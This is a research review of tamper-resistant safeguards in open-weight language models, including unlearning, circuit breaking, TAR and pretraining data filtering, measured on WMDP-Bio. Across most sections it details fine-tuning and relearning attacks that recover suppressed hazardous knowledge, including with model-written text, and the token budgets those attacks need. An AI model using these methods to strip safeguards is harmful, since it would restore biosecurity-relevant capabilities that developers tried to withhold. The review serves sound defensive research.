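# Model-generated training data and the robustness of tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight models

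## Safeguards, fine-tuning and the attacker's data

An open-weight language model, such as Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss, has parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) that anyone can download, run and alter. Some researchers try to build safeguards into those parameters so that the model will not help a user with, for instance, a biological weapon, even after an attacker has trained it further. The case that these safeguards will hold rests partly on the attacker needing good text on the dangerous subject, which is hard to get. Other language models can now write text on a great many subjects, so it may no longer be as hard to get.

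A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use the model, and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users who run a model on their own machines can leave out the filters, and that nobody can recall the copies. The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found an update excessively sycophantic. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. The remaining protection for an open-weight model is whatever its developer built into the weights before release.

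Users can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset, usually one much smaller than the original. As in earlier training, the model predicts each next word of a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more likely. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes to get a better medical assistant. The same procedure can remove a safeguard, because a safeguard in the weights is just a pattern of parameter values. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

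### The yardstick: WMDP-Bio

Much of the research on these safeguards uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The biology part is called WMDP-Bio. WMDP is a proxy benchmark, which tests related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. A direct test would itself publish the hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of it. The researchers also withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after training to suppress their knowledge of the subject, which is some evidence that the proxy tracks the dangerous capability.

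Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score as proof that it could combine facts into a working plan. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and built a second version of 1,076 items in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Li and colleagues count 1,520 biology questions in the full set, but *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives about 1,270, so small differences between scores in different papers mean little.

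The benchmark comes with a set of research papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, including those from which the question writers drew their questions. O'Brien and colleagues count 24,453 papers in the set. Researchers use them both to specify what training should suppress and to simulate an attacker trying to recover the suppressed knowledge. When the papers serve as the attacker's data, the test measures resistance to someone who already has text very closely matched to the benchmark.

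### Five kinds of safeguard

Refusal training is the oldest and most common safeguard. Developers collect judgements on which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one, either through a separate reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimisation). When the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. The training does not target what the model knows about the subject. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes earlier work in which a handful of fine-tuning steps broke this safeguard.

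Unlearning goes after the knowledge. It is training applied to a finished model to suppress something the model has already learned, and the standard example is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues first presented under the name CUT. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the representation, on which everything later in the computation depends. The method scrambles that list for dangerous texts and leaves it alone for the rest. Let x be a text from the set to forget, y an ordinary text, M(·) the representation in the model under training, and M₀(·) the representation in the frozen original. Training then minimises

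L = ‖M(x) − t‖² + α‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

where t is a target that carries no useful information about x, and α sets how much weight ordinary texts receive. In CUT the target is the original representation shifted in the direction that separates "you are a novice" from "you are an expert". In RMU, as Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, describe it, the target is a large step in a fixed random direction.

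On the model Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, while the score on MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answers from the model's internal representations. The probes did barely better than chance, and the team concluded that the method does more than mask the knowledge. However, the cybersecurity score recovered when they fine-tuned the model on cybersecurity text, which is evidence against that conclusion, and they concede that the method does not stop relearning in open models. Tamirisa and colleagues later applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and ran 26 different fine-tuning attacks on it. WMDP-Bio accuracy was 31.2% before the attacks and averaged 64.9% after them, compared with 70.5% for a model with no safeguard.

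Circuit breaking, developed by Zou and colleagues, is a similar method. It trains the model so that its internal representations while producing a harmful answer become orthogonal to the original ones. The loss is the cosine similarity between the new and old representations, cut off at zero so that training stops pushing them apart once they are orthogonal. As in unlearning, a second term limits changes on ordinary text. If the model starts a harmful answer instead of refusing, its output then tends to break down partway through. Because the method acts on the answer rather than the request, the wording of the request matters much less. In the team's prompt-based tests, the rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. After fine-tuning attacks, however, Tamirisa and colleagues measured an average compliance rate of 84.8% for the circuit-broken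 model, somewhat worse than the 72.5% for the same model with refusal training alone.

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model's safeguards by simulating attacks on them. The best-known version is TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each round, the program fine-tunes the current model as an attacker would, checks how well the safeguard held up, and adjusts the starting weights so that it will hold up better next time. For dangerous knowledge, the goal is for the attacked model to spread probability evenly over possible next words instead of favoring the right one. Under the same 26 attacks that undid RMU, the average WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. However, TAR substantially reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR was the first method for which anyone claimed strong resistance in models of this type, but it is now mostly of historical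 interest because a re-test later in 2024 overturned the claim by changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject from the training collection so that the model never learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues first searched every document for a list of terms associated with the subject. Their stricter version removed any document containing two or more of these terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed part of what the search had caught and restored the harmless documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data, and these withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards in the same study. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run.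 However, it does nothing for a model that has already been trained, and it does not stop a filtered model from using a dangerous document pasted into the prompt.

### Hidden and absent knowledge

Refusal training, unlearning, circuit breaking and TAR all start from a model that has already learned the subject. They leave what this reference calls hidden knowledge, which is still stored in the weights but blocked from appearing in the output. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, call the block a "wrapper", a thin layer of learned behaviour over capabilities that are otherwise intact. Filtering aims instead for absent knowledge, which the model never acquired and which someone would have to teach it.

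An outsider cannot tell from a low test score whether a model lacks the knowledge or the safeguard only hides it, and the linear probes on CUT suggest that inspecting the model's representations may not settle the question either. Fine-tuning the model on text that contains nothing about the subject is more informative. If the score recovers anyway, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The scores of the circuit-broken models soon recovered, while those of the filtered models did not. A score that stays low is weaker evidence, because the knowledge could still be present but well hidden.

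A model trained on filtered data can also retain some dangerous knowledge, because filters miss documents. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model can infer dangerous information from innocuous text that every filter would pass. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge.

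### Tamper resistance as a function

Tamper resistance is the amount of modification a safeguard withstands before the capability it blocks returns. To make that exact, fix a test s and a score τ that counts as "returned", say 60% on WMDP-Bio. Let θ be the safeguarded model, D the dataset, A the training method, and A(θ, D, b) the model that results when the attacker spends a budget b. Then

R(θ, D, A) = min { b : s(A(θ, D, b)) ≥ τ }

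which is the smallest budget that brings the capability back to the stated level, and infinity if no budget does. Evaluators count b in training steps, in tokens (the word fragments that models process) or in computing power. One condition belongs with the formula. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, note that an attacker whose model complies but has lost its fluency and usefulness has not succeeded, so the minimum should run only over models that still work.

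Published evaluations usually fix the budget, often at a few hundred steps, and report the final score instead of measuring R. A score below τ shows only that R is larger than the budget. Zloczower and colleagues object to this practice because the attacker decides how long to train after the developer has committed to a safeguard and released the model.

The same objection applies more strongly to D. R is a function of the dataset as well as the model, so a single robustness figure covers only one kind of data. Suppose a developer filters all cardiology out of a model's training text, and an evaluator finds that training on a hundred million tokens of cookery books does not raise its score on a cardiology exam. The finding is correct, but it doesn't show what training on a cardiology textbook would do. The attacker chooses both the dataset and the method, so the resistance that matters is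 the smallest value of R across all the options available to them. A new source of data can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. R also excludes the resources needed to obtain the dataset. The full modification budget covers steps, tokens, compute, data and skill, and an attack that needs little training may still be expensive if the text is hard to find or must be written by an expert.

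### Three kinds of fine-tuning data

Casper and colleagues cite several recent studies in which the content of the fine-tuning set strongly affected how well an attack worked. Three kinds of content need to be distinguished. The example here is a model that will not discuss drug doses.

Harmful completions are example answers that comply with requests a safeguarded model would refuse, such as direct replies to questions about doses. Training on them changes a model's willingness to answer. A model that has learned pharmacology but refuses to discuss it will start to answer, and its answers may well be right. A model trained without pharmacology will also start to answer, just as confidently, but will get the doses wrong. Zloczower and colleagues attack their models only with this kind of data, so their results apply much more to refusal than to missing knowledge.

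Domain text means documents containing the facts and methods of the subject, here pharmacology textbooks and journal papers. Training on domain text can remove a block on knowledge the model still has, but it is also the obvious way to teach the model knowledge it lacks. If a score recovers after this training, one cannot tell from the recovery alone which of the two happened.

Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text, such as the cookery books, can disrupt the safeguard but cannot teach the model any pharmacology. O'Brien and colleagues call this an exceptionally low-cost attack because the attacker needs no material on the subject. Where the attack works, the scarcity of that material offers no protection.

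The three kinds of data can overlap. For example, a set of long, accurate answers about doses is domain text in the form of completions. The overlap matters when a model writes the data, because "synthetic data" may refer to any of the three, and showing that a model can write compliant answers does not show that it can write a correct textbook.

Part of the case for tamper-resistant safeguards depends on attackers having difficulty obtaining human-written domain text to fine-tune the safeguarded model. Text written by another model, the generator, would remove that obstacle if it could replace the human-written text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far the need to obtain training data is a meaningful bottleneck. One view is that good domain text is the resource an attacker finds hardest to get, so a safeguard that forces the attacker to find it has real value. A second view is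 that most safeguards only hide knowledge, which fine-tuning on unrelated text restores. A third view is that the attacker does need domain text, but a capable generator can write it.

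## The case that domain data is the scarce resource

People who defend this view grant that fine-tuning can teach a model almost any subject if the attacker has the right text, but they expect the attacker to run short of text before running short of computing power. O'Brien and colleagues write that for anyone who wants to train dangerous knowledge into a filtered model, obtaining good data "may become a key bottleneck". This claim applies to knowledge the model lacks, since uncovering knowledge that is only hidden may take very little domain text. The view therefore depends on whether safeguards keep the subject out of the model, and on how much text it takes to teach it again.

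### The filtered models under attack

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web pages. The last 50 billion included a large share of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions, because the team wanted the unfiltered model to do reasonably well on WMDP-Bio so that any effect of filtering would show. The unfiltered model scored a little above 50% on the public benchmark. The team trained the filtered models on the same number of tokens, using some documents twice, so shorter training cannot explain their lower scores.

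On the 868 questions that are hard to guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the two main filtered models scored 35.4% and 34.0%. When the models rated each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones scored 24.4% and 26.8%, close to random guessing. Scores on the general exam MMLU differed little (44.9% against 43.2% and 44.8%). To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice tests, the team also trained filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 harmless test documents. This raised the biology score by about two points in both cases, so the gap remained. The gap is still only 8 to 12 points, in models that know little biology to begin with, and the attacks were attempts to close it.

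In the main attack, the team fine-tuned the models on the research papers that accompany WMDP, going through them twice for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The attacks in ten earlier studies that the team surveyed ran for between 8 and 3,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant over the whole run, though they don't specify what score would have counted as a failure.

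For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. In one version they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal representations to provoke bad behaviour and then trains against it. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the model rated each answer separately, but filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning. Filtering did worse in one case, when the team altered the internal representations directly instead of fine-tuning, and the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far. There was no such rise when the models rated each answer separately, and the team suspects that the attack had taught them tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

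The filtered models did not recover in the WikiText test described earlier. If they had, the scarcity of domain text would offer no protection. In another experiment, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from doing so, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

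An attacker who already holds the right document may therefore not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, because a person who can find the document can also read it. That argument is convincing for a single abstract but less so for thousands of technical papers, which few people could read and combine without help.

### From cheap steps to expensive text

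The team does not regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and know-how to continue, and a few thousand more steps take very little extra compute. By the study's figures, the full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a safeguard that fails after 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 delays the attacker by less than a day. The attack used 34 processor-hours, while training one of the models from scratch took roughly 15,600 on a slightly older chip.

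Filtering can protect a released model for longer than that only if something other than computing power limits the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the limit is data. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert input. Fewer people can assemble truly hazardous material than can build a harmless proxy, so a hazardous dataset should be harder to make.

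The earlier definition of R, the smallest training budget that brings a capability back, helps to show what the argument needs. Let a(D) be the cost of obtaining dataset D, and p the price of one unit of training. The attacker's total cost is

C(D) = a(D) + p · R(θ, D, A)

and the attacker picks the D that makes it smallest. Take again the model that never learned cardiology. Cookery books cost next to nothing, so a(D) is close to zero, but R is infinite, or at least larger than any budget anyone has tried. With cardiology textbooks R is finite and p is small, so nearly the whole cost is a(D). Cardiology textbooks are easy to buy. The scarcity view holds that dangerous subjects are different, and that for them every dataset with a manageable R has a large a(D).

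The WikiText runs are decent evidence that cheap, unrelated text does not work on a filtered model. The evidence that useful text is expensive is much weaker. The $200,000 paid for expert-written test questions as well as text, and an attacker does not need most of the questions. The text consists of published PubMed papers, which the WMDP team had to select but not write. But if the most dangerous material has never been published, nobody can collect it this way, and the true cost could be far higher than the team's.

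O'Brien and colleagues caution that the relationship between the effort put into a hazardous dataset and the success of fine-tuning on it is not well understood, and they leave it to future work. This matters because an attacker doesn't need an expert's dataset if a rough one works half as well at a hundredth of the price.

The experiment is also awkward evidence for scarcity because the simulated attacker was not short of text. It had the whole set of WMDP papers, and the filtered models still resisted the attack. This result supports filtering, but it leaves open how much text an attacker would need to succeed.

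### Resistance measured in real text

In three later studies, researchers continue the attack until it succeeds and count the tokens used. They all measure success by loss, the average penalty a model incurs for failing to predict the next token of a text, so lower is better. They train a reference model on unfiltered data and fine-tune the safeguarded model on real text from a harmless domain, either general biology or medicine, until its loss on unseen text from that domain matches the reference model's.

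*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), designed to cope with mistakes in the filter. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In the main model, the subject was biology and the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Text labelled as biology adjusts only the reserved part. A sample of the other text is processed with that part switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it, and the remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Biology that the labels missed tends to collect there too, so it is also removed. In a trial with a small bilingual model, where Spanish was the unwanted subject, the model retained only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled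 tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from about one million.

The main model had 254 million parameters and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which roughly 137 million (3.7%) were about biology. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to the reference loss. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. SGTM needed 92 million, as did a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. To overcome SGTM or the stricter filter, an attacker therefore had to supply about two-thirds as much biology as the unfiltered reference model had read, which is not far from teaching the subject from scratch.

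Filtering whole documents is imprecise because many documents mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that only about 23% of the web pages in their collection contained no medical tokens, and that about half the tokens in the pages a document filter would discard were not medical. They therefore trained a small classifier to label individual tokens and tried two ways of using the labels. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

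When trained with removal, the largest model tested (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Gaps in medical knowledge also showed in the answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal replied that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat".

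Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on PubMed papers. At the largest model size, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, masking took three times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Removal therefore took almost nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. The loss before fine-tuning poorly predicted how many tokens were needed. RMU started with a medical loss about three times as high as removal's, but most of the difference vanished within a couple of steps.

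All of these methods keep the subject away from the model or confine it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trains against it. It first removes the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step on a subset of the removed documents to make the actual next word less likely. The ordinary steps limit the damage to other subjects. The two kinds of step need separate running records of past adjustments. When they shared one record, the suppression looked far stronger at the end of pretraining, but almost all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

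The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each of Glarou and Jaggi's models needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token-level filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
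| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU does a little better than filtering here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models they had already filtered. At the largest size, token-level filtering required only about twice as much text as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's results imply a factor of almost nine. Both teams attacked with the same PubMed collection, so these ratios evidently depend on details of the training and do not carry over from one study to another. The rows are also not perfectly comparable, since the largest model had gentler suppression and a heavier token filter than the others.

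The models read about 20 tokens per parameter during pretraining, so the largest one read 20 × 1.03 billion, or 20.6 billion tokens. As shares of that total, the amounts needed to undo the two safeguards are

document filtering: 0.10 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005%, or one token in 200,000

DETER: 2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%, or one token in 10,000

The papers in the WMDP set average about 6,200 tokens (305 million tokens over two passes through 24,453 papers). At that length, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms and that every method they tested eventually reached the reference loss. Their results come from one pretraining run per model, and they don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or in truly hazardous domains.

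The first column of the table counts against the scarcity view. Parameters increase ninefold between the smallest and largest models, but the text needed to undo document filtering stays at about 100,000 tokens, so its share of pretraining falls from about 0.006% to 0.0005%. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. But an attacker has to obtain the text itself, so the absolute amount matters, and for plain document filtering that amount does not grow with model size. The amount needed to undo DETER grows more than fivefold over the same range.

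### How 0.10 million and 305 million can both be right

One filtered model caught up with its reference after 0.10 million tokens of domain text, while another resisted 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. Part of the difference comes from the scale of pretraining. The 305 million tokens are 0.055% of the larger model's 550 billion pretraining tokens, and as shares of pretraining the two figures differ by a factor of only about 110. The 0.10 million figure is also a measured value of R, the point at which the attack succeeded, whereas 305 million is the point at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped the attack.

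The most important difference is probably what the teams measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers without learning much medicine, but to answer a WMDP-Bio question it needs the relevant fact. Journal articles share a standard layout, stock phrases and a way of reporting statistics, and a few papers may be enough to teach these. The unfiltered reference model was trained mainly on educational web pages, without this extra training on PubMed. The fine-tuned model's familiarity with the style could therefore have offset its missing facts when its loss was compared with the reference model's.

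Two results fit this explanation, although neither settles it. Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack on the largest models well past the point of equal loss, to 0.08% of pretraining. The DETER models still did worse on medical exam questions than models with document filtering alone, so matching the reference on PubMed text had not removed the safeguard's effect. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 to 92 million tokens, about 2.3% to 2.5% of the pretraining total, to restore biology, also measured by loss. Their pretraining, fine-tuning and test texts all came from Wikipedia, so the filtered models already knew the style and had only the subject left to learn. The comparison with the *DETER* experiments is rough, because each step of Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice the total that undid document filtering in those experiments. Glarou and Jaggi also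 chose the attack settings that needed the fewest tokens.

The breadth of the domain has the same effect. Loss on PubMed is averaged over all of medicine, so almost any selection of medical papers will lower it a little. The questions in WMDP-Bio are on specialised topics, so a question about one laboratory technique becomes easier only if the training text covers that technique.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. The model that resisted 305 million tokens had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the other model's ratio. But the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering barely changed across the four model sizes in the table, so size alone probably explains little of the difference.

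Finally, the training text matched the test in different ways. In the *DETER* experiments, the training and test text came from the same collection of papers, so anything the model learned about such papers improved its result. The WMDP papers closely match the WMDP questions in content but not in form, because the model trains on articles but is tested with questions.

These differences explain how both findings can hold, but they do not show that the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have lasted longer than the smaller one on the loss test, because neither team used the other's measure. The 305 million tokens a developer might cite as the strength of a filter is a result for one exam, and 16 medical papers might have been enough on the loss measure.

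In all four studies, the attacker trained on research papers and Wikipedia articles written by people. O'Brien and colleagues had a model write training documents, but these were deliberately false and meant as a defence. The token counts are therefore values of R for human-written text. None of these studies measured a(D) or R for generated text, and both could be different.

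## The case that hidden knowledge returns without domain data

An attacker needs text on the dangerous subject only if the model does not already know it. On the second view, the data-access bottleneck never existed for safeguards that hide knowledge without removing it, because fine-tuning only has to uncover what the model already knows. In the cost formula above, some dataset D would have a small R and cost almost nothing to obtain.

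The evidence comes mainly from experiments on relearning. Researchers unlearn a collection of text (the forget set), fine-tune the model on other text, and check whether the forgotten material comes back. The result is informative only if the other text leaves out the answers, because otherwise the model may have learned them again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made this a condition of their experiments. They point out that an earlier study used the first three Harry Potter books as relearning text, and that those books answer some of that study's test questions.

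### How text can restore a fact it does not contain

Most unlearning methods average a penalty over every token of a text x in the forget set:

L(x) = (1/|x|) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

In gradient ascent, the simplest method, ℓ is the log-probability of the actual next token, so minimising L makes each token less likely given the tokens before it. Hu and colleagues observe that this can make the whole text improbable without removing the associations between its parts.

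An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model answers a question about a novel with "The author's full name is Maria Lund". The probability of this answer is a product:

P(answer | question) = P(opening words | question) × P(name | question, opening words)

Suppose both factors start at 0.95, so their product is about 0.90. If unlearning cuts the first factor to 0.001 but the second only to 0.90, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model seems to have forgotten Maria Lund. Fine-tuning on answers about other authors then restores the opening words, which returns the first factor to 0.95. The product rises to about 0.86, although the new text never mentions her.

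Hu and colleagues produced a similar effect in a toy experiment. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony", the model became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony", even though "Mark" was missing from the fine-tuning text. The pair returned more often when it had occurred more often in the original strings. After the longest fine-tuning tested, the success rate for recovering the pair was 100% for seven occurrences, 23% for three and zero for one. Facts that appear often in a model's training data should therefore return more easily than rare ones.

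### Public articles and model-written paragraphs

The same team tested relearning on more realistic material. They trained a model on Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, unlearned that material, and then fine-tuned the model on a sample of it that excluded every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after relearning. In this experiment and a similar one on fictitious authors, the relearned models produced the missing names over 70% of the time after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning.

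An attacker would need part of the forget set to do this, so Hu and colleagues also tried text that anyone could obtain. GPT-4 wrote general facts about the main Harry Potter characters, and fine-tuning on them helped an unlearned model reproduce passages of a novel it had once memorised. For WMDP, the team picked 15 questions, found related public articles, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question.

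They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27, and the same model averaged 6.2 after relearning. They also unlearned Zephyr-7B by training only a small set of added parameters. Its score fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after unlearning and rose to 5.2 after relearning.

These scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The judge rated how well a reply addressed the question, so a fluent and relevant reply could earn a good score even if it was wrong. Gradient ascent often leaves a model producing garbled text on the forgotten subject, so part of the rise from 1.27 may reflect the return of readable English. The Hermione test does not have this weakness because it checks only whether the model gives the name. After relearning, the RMU model again chose the right options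 in multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences on the forgotten subject.

### How closely related the text must be

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team with the same lead researcher, built BLUR, an unlearning benchmark that includes relearning text at three levels of relevance. The most relevant text is on or near the forgotten subject. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the middle level, which covers wizards and magic for Harry Potter, college biology for WMDP, and car brands for RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. The least relevant text is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a mock-Latin filler.

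The score is the length of the longest sequence of words that the new answer shares, in order, with the original model's answer, divided by the length of the original answer. A new answer that repeats the original word for word scores 1. The table shows averages across three unlearning methods.

| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | Closest text | Middle level | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
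| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Famous people | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that relearning works better with more relevant text. They also write that relearning raised the score for every dataset and every method, but in their own figures Lorem Ipsum lowered the score on famous people under all three methods. Text on car brands restored almost as much knowledge of famous people as text on films and celebrities did, and slightly more under one method.

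The largest gain in the table, for Harry Potter, comes partly from ordinary learning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reprints some of the text and the test questions. The closest text gives Harry's date of birth, and one of the questions asks for it.

The score is also crude. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores only 0.5.

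Yoon and colleagues also object that BLUR did not control for the amount of training. Its relearning sets differ in size, and each model went through its set once, so a larger set meant more updates to the model. Recovery also rises and falls during fine-tuning, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum did about as well as the other two sets. Taking the best of several measurements somewhat overstates recovery for every set, but it is a reasonable measure of the threat because an attacker can also keep the best version of the model.

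### Sentence form instead of subject

Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form, more than subject, explains why some texts restore hidden knowledge better than others. Their main experiment uses TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model trained on the whole dataset, made it unlearn ten authors, and tested whether it would still give those authors' full names.

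They compared two relearning sets. The first set asked about the ten forgotten authors but never for their names, with questions such as where a given author was born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording as the test questions, but only for authors the model had not unlearned. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits d needed to turn one sentence into another:

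Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

In one comparison, fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors restored none of the names at any point, while fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored up to 80% of them. As a control, Yoon and colleagues used the same two sets of questions to fine-tune a model that had never been trained on the ten forgotten authors. It recovered none of the names at any point, so the questions themselves did not reveal them.

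The explanation resembles the invented Maria Lund example. The forgotten questions and answers all followed a few stock patterns, and unlearning suppressed those patterns much more than the names. The team checked this by giving the unlearned model the opening words of the answer, so that it had to add only the name. It gave the right name in about 90% of cases, without any fine-tuning. A few results from the earlier name experiment also support this explanation. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" and gibberish each restored the pair 9% of the time, while English women's names restored it 20% of the time.

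TOFU's repetitive questions make it unusually favourable to this explanation, so Yoon and colleagues also tried ten Harry Potter trivia questions whose answers the model knew from its original training. BLUR's paragraphs about Harry did little to restore those answers, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. Trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored the answers strongly.

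In a third experiment, the forgotten text was a passage from a review article on enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. Matching the form of that text mattered more than matching the form of the test. Sentences copied from the article, with key terms replaced by unrelated words, restored nearly everything, while nonsense questions in the style of the test restored much less. The team calls the altered article topically detached, but it still names one of the enzymes, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of form from that of subject. The test also had only five questions.

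The form explanation also fits BLUR less well than Yoon and colleagues suggest. All of BLUR's relearning sets, including Lorem Ipsum, have similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.23, so the scores may reflect little more than the overlap between any two texts. If Lorem Ipsum restores as much knowledge of Harry Potter as English text about Harry Potter does, neither form nor subject convincingly explains the recovery. Perhaps almost any further training disturbs a weak suppression, and text in the right form does so faster.

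### Paraphrasing the forget set

Yoon and colleagues propose having another model paraphrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, so that no single pattern dominates and the training has to suppress the names themselves. They used GPT-4o for this and found that the much smaller Llama-3-8B did nearly as well. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrases, no forgotten names came back during relearning, and supplying the opening words no longer recovered them either. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, and its average score on questions about the remaining authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

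This is good evidence against the attack the team ran, which kept the original wording of the relearning questions. The team did not test whether an attacker could do better by varying the wording too.

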